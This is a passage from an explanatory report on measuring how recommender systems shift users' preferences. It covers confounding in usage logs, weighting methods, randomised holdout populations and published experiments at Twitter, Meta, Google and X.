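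The inconsistency score is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across a random selection of requests, and it does not use repeated items. An annotator who sees a large difference between a mild privacy request and a severe one will score as more inconsistent than one who rates everything about privacy at 80. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the choice of annotators affects the outcome. This does not show that the other half lacked preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

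### Moral judgements over two weeks

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) has better data on repetition. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognise the pairs. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

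On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. Nobody was trying to influence them, so figures like these can serve as a baseline for how much answers vary without an AI system's influence. A person who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a study that counted every reversal as a changed preference would find a lot of change even if there was none.

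Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decide. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how much more often than chance a person's models agreed about 10,000 random pairs. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). When they divided participants at the median on both measures, 147 were stable in both their answers and their models, 153 were unstable in both, and 104 were stable in only one. One type of model trained on each individual's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both.

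Even with this much repetition, researchers cannot tell why someone changed. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired and taken shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Or practice may have helped them work out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices would look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

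### When asking changes the answer

Each extra question can itself change what it is meant to measure. McCambridge and colleagues give the example of a health study that asks people how often they cycle. The question may prompt a participant with a bicycle in the shed to start riding more, which raises the level of cycling that the study set out to measure.

Being surveyed sometimes changes what people do later. *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) reports five field experiments in which researchers randomly chose whom to survey, then tracked behaviour using data that did not depend on what people reported. In the three health experiments, being surveyed made people more likely to use water treatment products or take up medical insurance. Frequent questions about diarrhoea also biased an estimate of the benefit of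 cleaner source water. In the other two experiments, on small loans, surveys had no detectable effect on borrowing.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs for short survey experiments across six studies. It found that asking a question before as well as after a treatment made estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias, though the participants were mostly practised survey-takers. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated the comparison with 13,163 US adults and again found minimal bias, although asking beforehand made the measured effects slightly smaller. But a survey that lasts minutes is a weak test of how asking a question affects people over months. On the news app, a question about politics in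 January could prompt a few extra clicks, leading the recommender to show more politics until June.

Measuring some people only at the end can show whether the first measurement itself changes preferences. Solomon described this problem in 1949, and the design named after him has four groups. The news app would give the probe menu to half of its recommender users and half of its holdout population at the start and again after six months. Everyone else would get it only after six months. Because people are assigned to the halves at random, the halves should begin with similar preferences on average, so the missing first measurement does not bias the comparison.

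Suppose the readers who answered twice end at 30% with the recommender and 25% without it. If those who answered only once show the same figures, the early question made no detectable difference. If they show 27% and 22%, the early question raised interest in politics by 3 points in both groups, and the gap is still 5 points. But if they show 28% and 25%, the gap is only 3 points among readers who answered once. The other 2 points come from the early question and the recommender acting together, and the company should report 3 points as the recommender's effect on ordinary readers.

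## What usage logs can and cannot reveal

Probe menus and randomly chosen comparison groups take planning, so most companies start with a log of what the system showed each person and what the person did next. Such a log can cover millions of people over several years. But it is hard to interpret because the system chose what to show people based on their apparent preferences, which are what the company wants to study.

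### The feedback loop drawn out over time

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Drawing the feedback loop as a circle hides the order of events, so researchers unroll it and give each variable a separate copy for each time step. If a step on the news app is one month, the arrows are:

- A reader's preferences in January, and the articles the app shows in January, affect what the reader clicks that month.
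- January's clicks affect the system's estimate of the reader's interests.
- That estimate affects which articles the app shows in February.
- February's articles affect the reader's preferences in March, as do the preferences the reader already had.

The company wants to measure the arrow from exposure to later preferences, but another path connects them. Readers who already like politics in January click on it, so the system raises its estimate of their interest and the app shows them more politics in February. In March they still like politics. Exposure and later preferences would therefore be correlated even if exposure had no effect. This is confounding, in which a common cause of two things makes one look like the cause of the other. Here the common cause is the earlier preference, which affects exposure through the system's estimate.

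### A worked case with 1,000 users

Suppose 500 of an app's 1,000 users lean towards politics. The system heavily exposes 400 of these users and 100 of the others to political content. Six months later, everyone chooses from the same probe menu. Without heavy exposure, users who lean towards politics choose it 40% of the time and the others choose it 20% of the time. Heavy exposure adds 5 percentage points in both groups.

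| | Heavy exposure | Light exposure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning users | 400 users, 45% | 100 users, 40% | 5 points |
| Other users | 100 users, 25% | 400 users, 20% | 5 points |
| Everyone | 500 users, 41% | 500 users, 24% | 17 points |

Heavily exposed users differ from lightly exposed ones by an average of 17 points, but only 5 of those points are an effect of exposure. The other 12 arise because 80% of the heavily exposed users lean towards politics, compared with 20% of the lightly exposed. Comparing heavily and lightly exposed users who have the same leaning gives the true effect of 5 points.

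If the company does not know who leans towards politics, it has only the bottom row. The same row would appear if leaning made no difference and exposure added 17 points, or if exposure did nothing and leaning users chose politics about 28 points more often than the others. More data of the same kind would not help decide between these explanations.

Adjusting for a rough measure of leaning removes surprisingly little of the error. Suppose a sign-up questionnaire classifies 80% of users correctly, regardless of their exposure. Comparing users with the same result still gives an estimated effect of 13.8 points, because each group includes both users who lean and users who don't.

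Knowing exactly which users lean is not enough if the system gives them all the same exposure. Suppose all 500 leaning users get heavy exposure. The company can still estimate the effect on users who do not lean, but it has no lightly exposed leaning users for comparison. Applying the 5-point estimate to leaning users would be a guess, since they might respond more or less strongly. If the system also gave everyone else light exposure, the company would see 45% in one group and 20% in the other, but could not tell how much of the 25-point gap exposure had caused.

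### The assumptions behind an adjustment

Estimating an effect from a log therefore requires three assumptions:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** The log contains everything needed to account for the common causes of exposure and later choices.
- **Overlap**, also called positivity. Every kind of user has some chance of receiving each level of exposure.
- **A correct model.** Real users differ in thousands of ways, so analysts cannot simply compare the cells of a small table. They need a statistical model of who gets which exposure or of how people respond, and the model has to be approximately right.

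When exposure continues for months, the first two assumptions must hold at every step. *Optimal Balancing of Time-Dependent Confounders for Marginal Structural Models* (2018) defines the sequential version of "no unmeasured confounding". It requires that, among people with the same history of exposure and confounders, the exposure each person gets next is unrelated to how they would respond to it.

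A reader's interest halfway through also creates a problem, because it is both a result of earlier exposure and a cause of later exposure. Suppose heavy exposure works only by turning a quarter of the non-leaning users into leaning ones by month three, which raises politics' share among these users from 20% to 25%. If an analyst compares only users with the same leaning at month three, the comparison will show no effect, because users who lean choose politics 40% of the time whatever their earlier exposure. But an analyst who ignores that leaning cannot account for its influence on exposure in months four to six. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with treatments that doctors adjust as a patient's condition changes. *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments* explains that ordinary regression adjustment blocks the part of the effect that runs through the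 confounder.

Inverse-probability weighting avoids this. Analysts estimate each person's probability of getting the exposure they got, then weight that person by one divided by this probability. In the worked case, a leaning user had an 80% chance of heavy exposure, so each heavily exposed leaning user counts as 1.25 people. A user who does not lean had only a 20% chance, so each heavily exposed one counts as 5. The groups of 400 and 100 then each count as 500 people, and the weighted average is 35%. The same calculation for light exposure gives 30%, so the difference is 5 points. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* describes the weighted group as a pseudo-population, in which the confounders are balanced.

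Over several months, analysts multiply each user's weights from every step, without having to hold the user's interest midway through the period fixed. This makes the estimate unstable, because a few unusual users can determine the result. For example, a user who had a 20% chance of their actual exposure in each of six months counts as 15,625 people. If some exposure had no chance of occurring, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero.

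Adjusting for more of each person's history makes unmeasured confounding less likely but overlap harder to achieve. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) demonstrated this with data on US avocado prices and sales, treating price as the system's action. They sorted prices and sales into high and low, then adjusted for past sales. With three past periods, every sales history had occurred with both high and low prices, but with nine, histories that had never occurred with a high price made up 25.9% of the data.

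### Why logged randomness helps

The company's one advantage over an outside researcher is that it can record the system's estimate. Suppose the app labels each user as political or not, and labels seven-eighths of each group correctly. It then runs a lottery that gives heavy exposure to 90% of the users it labelled political and 10% of the rest. As before, 80% of leaning users and 20% of the others get heavy exposure.

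| | Heavy exposure | Light exposure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled political | 42.5% | 37.5% | 5 points |
| Labelled not political | 27.5% | 22.5% | 5 points |

The company gets the right answer without knowing which users really lean. The label is sometimes wrong, as the questionnaire was, but here leaning affects exposure only through the label. Among users with the same label, the lottery alone decides who gets heavy exposure. The company does not need to keep the label if it logs each user's probability of heavy exposure, because it can calculate the weights from that probability.

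In practice, companies often discard the information that makes this possible. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the advertising company Criteo, describes a team that adds a user feature to its recommender, later drops it to save engineering effort, and retrains on the previous day's log. The old recommender used the feature to choose items and the new model ignores it, so the feature becomes a confounder. In their simulation, the click rate fell the next day and recovered once the log came from the simpler system. During an A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions), the drop lasted for the whole test if both versions trained on a shared log. Training each version on its own log fixed this but left less data for each.

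Exposure also depends on factors that the company's ranking doesn't take into account. A reader who is excited about an election may open the app more often and scroll further, and so see more politics. *PUID* (2026) lists users' intentions and finances among the hidden factors that can affect both exposure and feedback, and groups the remedies into two families. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how strong the hidden factors are and prepares for the worst case within that limit. Data fusion combines the log with other data, such as a randomised experiment. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes a correction for one kind of hidden confounding. The correction needs no randomised data, but it assumes that the hidden factors follow a particular kind of distribution, such as a normal distribution, which is hard to check from a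 log alone.

If the ranking has no random element, recording its inputs and outputs is generally not enough to identify its effect on users. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that when a prediction is a fixed function of a person's features, data on features, predictions and outcomes cannot identify the prediction's effect without further assumptions. Two people with the same features always get the same prediction, so any apparent effect of the prediction could equally be an effect of the features.

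Researchers have also found ways around the problem. The simplest is to randomize some of what the app shows. A sharp cut-off can also help. If the app shows much more political content to everyone with an estimated interest above 0.5, readers at 0.51 and 0.49 are nearly alike but see different feeds. Comparing them shows the effect of exposure near the cut-off, but applying that result to committed political readers takes extra assumptions.

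Cheng and colleagues showed that unexpected events are another source of variation. If the price of Bitcoin jumps, more people watch cryptocurrency videos, and the platform responds by recommending more of them. Two viewers with the same habits this week may then get different recommendations because their habits differed last week. Cheng and colleagues proved that, in their general model, one such shock is not enough to identify the platform's effect on consumption, but shocks in two consecutive periods are, even if the platform's algorithm is deterministic. The proof assumes that the algorithm responds sufficiently to changes in consumption and that only the most recent period matters directly. A lasting interest that recent viewing does not reflect would violate the second assumption.

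The newest work uses randomness that systems already contain. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose that each interaction's log also include an item that the algorithm could have shown but did not, and the ratio of the two items' probabilities. Suppose the algorithm chose at random between a political article and a sports article for one slot. Among readers with this pair, those who got politics should have started with the same leanings as those who got sport, after weighting by the probability ratio. This holds even if nobody knows why the algorithm considered that pair. For a chatbot, the unshown item can be a second answer that the developer generates to the same message but does not send.

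The estimate combines the effect of a feature with the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. If a chatbot's friendlier answers also tend to be longer, the estimate includes the effect of the extra length. Athey and colleagues point out that this is the relevant quantity for a developer who plans to make the same algorithm friendlier, but it would mislead a psychologist who wants to study friendliness alone.

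### Correcting for the system's own recommendations

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, built a training method on the fact that the loop runs through the system's estimate. They call it causal adjustment for feedback loops, or CAFL. It works as follows:

1. The recommender begins by showing random items, collects ratings and estimates users' tastes.
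2. At each later step, the latest estimate determines the probability of recommending each item to each user, and the system records that probability.
3. When the recommender retrains, it weights each rating by one divided by the recorded probability. A rating of an item with a 2% chance of being recommended counts ten times as much as one with a 20% chance.
4. Many recommenders never show a user the same item twice, so the item's probability falls to zero and the weight no longer exists. CAFL fills this gap with data from steps at which the recommender could have shown the item.

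Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL in simulations. In one, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, they measured the mean squared error of predicted ratings on randomly chosen items. The error was 2.001 without correction and 1.818 with CAFL, a reduction of about 9%. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) had earlier proposed estimating the probabilities from each user's rating history, and that method reached 1.896. In two other simulated environments, a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items usually predicted better than CAFL, so the weights recovered only part of what random data would have provided.

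These results concern predictions of what users like. As step 4 shows, January ratings can stand in for missing June ratings only if the person would have responded the same way in both months. Krauth and colleagues state this as an assumption, and a recommender that changed people's tastes would violate it.

### Recovering "intrinsic" ratings from a single snapshot

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, attempted something more ambitious. They started with one table of users' ratings, without dates or any record of what the system recommended, and tried to remove the recommender's contribution. They wrote the table as

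R_obs = R_true + R_recom

where R_obs holds the observed ratings, R_true the ratings that reflect users' own preferences, and R_recom the recommender's contribution. R_true includes the influence of friends and advertising, so it corresponds to a world without the recommender and not to one without influence.

One equation cannot determine two unknown tables, so Sinha and colleagues assumed a particular kind of recommender. It predicts a user's missing ratings from their ratings of similar items, and users adopt some of these predictions as their own ratings. Nobody knows which recommendations each user followed, so they represented all of these choices with a single number α, between 0 and 1. They also assumed that each further round of feedback adds less than the one before, so that the recommender cannot dominate the data.

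With these assumptions, the calculation is short. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, breaks a table into patterns, such as a tendency for people who like thrillers to like crime films too. Each pattern has a strength σ. After some rescaling of the ratings, the assumed feedback keeps the patterns but strengthens them:

σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − α · σ_true²)

The method solves this equation for σ_true and rebuilds the table with the original strengths. With α = 1, for example, it reduces an observed strength of 0.67 to 0.5 and one of 2.22 to 0.8. Stronger patterns shrink by a larger proportion because feedback would have amplified them more.

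Sinha and colleagues then scored real datasets by the share of ratings that appeared to show a recommender's influence:

| Dataset | Known feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (two sets of joke ratings) | No recommender | 0.04 and 0.05 |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | Weak | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | Social influence | 0.15 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 0.27 |
| MovieLens (three sets of film ratings) | Recommender | 0.28 to 0.38 |

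The ordering is encouraging, especially for MusicLab, where the two versions differed in whether listeners could see how often others had downloaded a song. It is weaker evidence about individual ratings, because nobody knows how Netflix users would have rated films without the recommender. The formula also shrinks any strong pattern, whatever produced it. If thriller fans liked crime films long before they joined, the method would attribute part of that taste to the recommender. Sinha and colleagues interpret Netflix's lower score relative to MovieLens as a sign that its recommendations matched people's true tastes better, but a recommender with less influence could also produce a lower score.

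### When the preferences themselves have moved

Both methods treat true preferences as fixed. Krauth and colleagues' graph has arrows from true preferences to the ratings at every step, but none from recommendations back to preferences. Sinha and colleagues call R_true a "convenient fiction" and never update it as the loop runs. These methods can correct biased data about stable preferences, but they cannot detect preference changes caused by the system.

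Suppose one reader chooses politics 25% of the time for six months, while the feed gradually moves another from 20% to 30%. A model that fits one fixed preference to each reader estimates about 25% for both. Weights correct which articles contribute to the estimate, but even perfect weights would not let the model represent a change in preference.

Krauth and colleagues mention that CAFL could use a model in which preferences vary with time. Such a model could detect the second reader's rise, but an election could produce the same curve as the feed. Identifying the cause requires a causal graph with an arrow from past exposure to present preference. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2022) includes something close to this arrow, since a user's history affects both what the system shows next and how much the user likes it. The paper's example is a fan who has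 watched so many action films that another one no longer appeals, but this may be satiation and not a change of taste.

Changes in a log can also come from the order in which a system shows things. Pan and colleagues plotted ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Average ratings jumped after each user's first 15 ratings, when personalised recommendations began, and then declined steadily. Pan and colleagues guess that the site recommended the best-rated films first, but the decline could look like people losing interest in films.

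People may also be discovering tastes they already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn what they like by trying things. If they always encounter the same kinds of goods together, they cannot tell which ones they enjoy, and their evaluations can shift and contradict each other even though their underlying preferences are stable. A narrow feed could therefore make readers' preferences appear to change while making it harder for both the readers and the company to learn what those preferences are.

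Deliberate variation in the feed helps with this, and *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) includes a model in which routine feedback may carry no information about a user's underlying preference. But small random variations are a poor way to study slow change. Suppose the news app fills 27 slots a day at random, with a one-in-three chance of politics each time. After six months, each reader has seen almost 5,000 articles, and for about 95% of readers politics' share is within 1.4 points of one-third. The log then contains many comparisons between one political article and one sports article, but almost none between six months of heavy political exposure and six months of light exposure. To get those, the company has to keep different groups of readers on different feeds for months, as it does with a holdout population.

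## Running a randomised holdout population

A company should choose its holdout population before releasing the system, because nobody who has used a recommender for a year can go back to never having used it.

### The procedure

1. Choose the unit of assignment, such as a person, a household or a region.
2. Before anyone has used the recommender, assign the units at random to the recommender or to the baseline policy. If the recommender is already running, assign new users as they sign up.
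3. Write down in advance the baseline policy, the length of the comparison and the outcomes that will count.
4. At the end, give both groups the same probe menu.
5. Subtract the holdout population's average from the recommender users' average.

On the news app, politics made up 30% of probe choices among recommender users and 25% in the holdout population, so the estimated induced change is 5 percentage points relative to a chronological feed.

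Randomising individual readers gives the most precise estimate for a given number of people, but two people who share a tablet also share a feed. Randomising households avoids this problem, and randomising regions also keeps most conversations between neighbours within one group. But readers in the same region tend to resemble each other, so each extra reader adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readers per region and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With 1,000 readers per region and a correlation of only 0.01, the company would need about 11 times as many readers as individual assignment would require.

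Short comparisons can understate an effect or even get its direction wrong. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month experiment would have suggested. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of smokers who quit for two weeks. They become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look good for them.

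Choosing the outcomes in advance helps prevent false positives. If a company tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the recommender affects none of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.

### How many people it takes

Suppose each reader picks one article from the probe menu. Even if the recommender has no effect, the two groups' results will differ a little by chance. The typical size of this chance difference is the standard error. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 makes the estimate clear that threshold 80% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is then

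n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions choosing politics in the two groups. For 25% against 30%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 people per group. For 25% against 26%, it gives about 30,000. Because the difference is squared, an effect one-fifth the size requires roughly 25 times as many people.

Detecting an effect is also easier than measuring its size. With 1,250 people per group, an observed gap of 5 points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5 points.

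The groups need not be the same size. If the company surveys a very large number of recommender users, almost all the uncertainty comes from the holdout population, which then needs only about 590 people to detect the 5-point effect or 14,700 to detect the 1-point effect. An app with 1.5 million readers could detect the 1-point effect by holding out 1% of them, provided nearly all of those people answered the probe.

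These figures apply only if people stay on the feed they are given. If some holdout readers find the recommender in the settings menu and turn it on, the two groups become more alike, and the company needs more people to detect the smaller difference.

| People needed per group | To detect 25% against 30% | To detect 25% against 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the assigned feed | 1,250 | 30,000 |
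| 15% of the holdout population use the recommender | 1,740 | 41,000 |
| 15% of each group use the other group's feed | 2,550 | 61,000 |

The standard solution is to count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who switched, because dropping them would undo the randomisation. Researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. In the bottom row of the table, a true effect of 5 points would appear as 3.5. The company can recover the 5 points by dividing 3.5 by the difference in actual use (85% − 15% = 70%), if assignment affects people only through the feed they use. The result then applies to readers who would use whichever feed they were given.

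### Holdouts at Twitter and Facebook

Twitter ran one of the largest holdouts that researchers have described. When it introduced a personalised timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a reverse-chronological feed of the accounts they followed. By the time of *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021), this group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, none of which had ever had a personalised timeline. The researchers compared this group with a sample of users who had the personalised timeline, equal in size to 4% of all other accounts.

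"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" measured amplification, which is how much further a set of tweets reached on personalised timelines than on chronological ones. If 20% of the holdout population and 30% of the comparison sample saw at least one tweet from a party, the party's amplification was 50%. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

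Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries over four and a half months in 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where the algorithm amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found no evidence that the algorithm favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties.

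These results show only that Twitter's algorithm exposed people to more political tweets, not that anyone came to prefer different politicians or wanted to read more about politics. The researchers did not ask users what they thought or offer both groups the same choices. Doing so would have let the holdout measure induced change, and the population was large enough to detect effects well below one percentage point.

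Facebook has come closer to the full procedure, though for ads rather than its feed. Since 2013 it has randomly assigned some new users to a group that sees almost no ads, and by 2022 this group made up 0.5% of all users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, some of whom worked for Facebook's owner Meta, surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, drawn from this group and from users who see the usual ads. They offered each person a sum, randomly chosen between $5 and $100 in the US, to stop using Facebook for a month, and carried out a random 2% of the choices so that people had a reason to answer honestly.

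The median person wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with ads, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. A company that inferred preferences from time spent would have concluded that ads made people value Facebook less, which the survey does not support. But the survey could not reliably detect a difference of less than $3.18. It also covered only people who still used Facebook at least monthly, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away.

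### Giving both groups the same feed afterwards

Companies do not need a survey to separate learned changes from the immediate effect of a different feed. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google did this when studying ads blindness, in which people who have seen many poor ads become less likely to look at or click on any ad. In an ordinary experiment, a group that sees more ads may click more because there is more to click on, and this immediate effect can hide a slow change in people's willingness to click.

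Their solution was to add a post-period. For several months, one group of users gets version A and the other gets version B. Then, in the post-period, both groups get the same version. Because the ads no longer differ between the groups, any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the users experienced earlier. The researchers also compare the groups under identical conditions before the experiment, to check that they started out alike.

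On the news app, the company could move the recommender users to the chronological feed after six months, so that the whole feed serves as a probe menu. If the choice model fitted to the probe results is right, about 5 points of the 9-point gap in clicks would remain.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To follow changes as they happen, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment that gives version B to a fresh random set of browsers each day, from a large pool that otherwise gets A. These browsers and the long-term B group see the same version that day, but only the long-term group has months of experience with it. Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the direction depended on the quality of the ads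 people had seen or clicked on before.

People can learn to behave differently without their preferences changing. Someone who discovers that the ads are usually irrelevant will stop looking at them, even though they still want a new bicycle just as much. The method also requires both groups to get the same content, which is easier with search ads than with personalised feeds. If the news app instead gave both groups the recommender, the recommender would choose different articles for people with different histories, and the gap in clicks would again reflect both what people prefer and what they were shown.

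### Switching a feed on and switching it off

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X shows how much participants' initial feed matters. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers paid everyone to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. They could then separately measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had it off and of switching it off for people who had it on.

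Gauthier and colleagues analysed individual survey answers and also combined all their questions about policy and current political news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off had no detectable effect on the index. The experiment on switching off had 3,759 of the 4,965 participants, compared with 1,206 in the one on switching on, so a small sample does not explain the null result.

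The accounts people began following under the algorithm help explain the asymmetry, because they also changed those people's chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed off it, a relative increase of 60%. Moving everyone to the chronological feed at the end would therefore not have given both groups the same exposure.

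The study has limitations. About 85% of participants reported sticking to their assigned feed always or most of the time, but the researchers could check this directly only for those who installed a browser extension. Estimates that corrected for non-compliance were very similar. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen to leave the default. They were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences did not change the results, but people who turn algorithms off may react to them differently in ways the survey did not capture. The index also does not measure only preferences. Participants' rankings of policy areas by priority are preferences in the strict sense, but their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump may reflect new beliefs.

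The best-known earlier experiment only switched the algorithm off. Academics working with Meta recruited US adults through invitations on Facebook and Instagram, and randomly moved some of them to a chronological feed for about three months around the 2020 election, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). These users spent much less time on both platforms, and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The researchers found no significant change in political polarisation, knowledge of the election or political participation.

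Because every participant had already been using Facebook or Instagram, this result is much weaker evidence that feed algorithms do not affect political attitudes than many people take it to be. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare it to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. Those users would remain about as fluent as before, but that would not show that Duolingo does not teach languages. On X, switching the algorithm off also produced a null result, but switching it on had an effect. The platforms, years and outcomes differed, so this does not prove that Facebook's algorithm had a similar effect, but the Meta experiment could not have ruled one out.

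Suppose the news app company had no holdout population and instead withdrew the recommender from half its users after six months. If those users' share of political choices fell from 30% to 29% over the next seven weeks, the experiment would measure an effect of 1 point, although the recommender had raised it by 5. With 1,250 people per group, the experiment would probably detect no effect. Withdrawal studies are still useful for estimating what would happen if a company or regulator switched the algorithm off now, but they cannot recreate a population that has never used it.

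### Influence that reaches the holdout population

Subtracting one group's average from the other's assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own feed, which is rarely true on a social platform. Huszár and colleagues point out that people in Twitter's holdout population saw tweets that others had shared from personalised timelines. Iyer gives the same problem as a possible reason for the null results at Meta. This spillover usually makes the two groups more alike, so the system's effect looks smaller than it is.

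Suppose politics would make up 23% of probe choices if nobody had the news app's recommender. Recommender users talk about what they read, and editors commission more of the stories that do well, which raises the holdout population's figure to 25%. The company then measures an induced change of 5 points, although introducing the recommender moved its users by 7. Spillover could also make the experiment overstate the effect, for example if holdout readers got sick of their friends' political posts and turned to sport.

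A holdout population may be no guide to an algorithm's effects on a whole society. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the problem to an experiment on a power grid. If researchers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. Either way, the two groups look the same, and the researchers wrongly conclude that demand does not cause blackouts. Similarly, a holdout of 1% of users can show what happens to a person who lives without the algorithm when almost everyone else has it, but not what public debate would be like if nobody had it.

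Spillover can also occur through training data, as in the Criteo simulation where both versions learned from a shared log. For example, if a new version gets people to engage with more recent posts, their engagement also trains the old version (*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, 2025). *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan and Lin, 2023) calls this "symbiosis bias" and confirms that it affected the results of a large experiment on a global recommender. A holdout population kept on the previous version of a recommender still has this problem, but one given a chronological feed avoids it because the feed does not learn.

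Brennan and Lin tested three remedies in simulations. A company can assign whole clusters of users to the same group, train each algorithm only on its own group's data, or divide the catalogue as well as the users so that each algorithm has its own items. All three reduced the bias but had drawbacks, such as leaving each algorithm with less data. Clusters based on real friendships can also limit spillover between people, but the company then needs larger samples, as it does with regional assignment.

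### People who leave

Some people will stop using the app or ignore the final survey. The comparison remains fair if the same kinds of people leave both groups. But a chronological feed may bore people, so the holdout group can lose more readers than the recommender group, and casual readers may leave first. The company also has to start with more people to allow for these losses. To finish with 1,250 per group after losing 22%, it needs about 1,600 per group at the start.

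Even a moderate difference in response rates can make a result useless. Suppose 90% of recommender users answer the final probe but only 80% of holdout readers do. One in nine of the recommender users who answered would then not have answered if they had been in the holdout population, and the company does not know which ones. If they all chose politics, removing them lowers the recommender group's share choosing politics from 30% to 21%. If none of them did, it rises to 34%. Against 25% in the holdout population, the true effect could be anything from −4 to +9 points. These limits, called Lee bounds, rest on the assumption that anyone who would answer from the holdout population would also answer from the recommender group.

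Gauthier and colleagues lost 21.9% of participants from one feed and 21.7% from the other. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than people who did not (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers calculated Lee bounds and concluded that attrition did not drive the results. Attrition is a harder problem for a holdout that runs for years, so the company should record from the first day who leaves each group and when.

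### Whether it is fair to hold people out

Medical researchers have publicly discussed the ethics of holdouts in more detail than technology companies have. They focus on risk scores, which predict who is likely to fall ill so that doctors can treat them early. Patients in a holdout population get no score and may miss a useful treatment. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that holding people out without informed consent may damage trust in the health system. But volunteers may differ from other patients, in which case a score based only on them could harm everyone. The paper suggests that assigning whole clusters of patients may add ethical safeguards without biasing the results, if the clusters are suitable.

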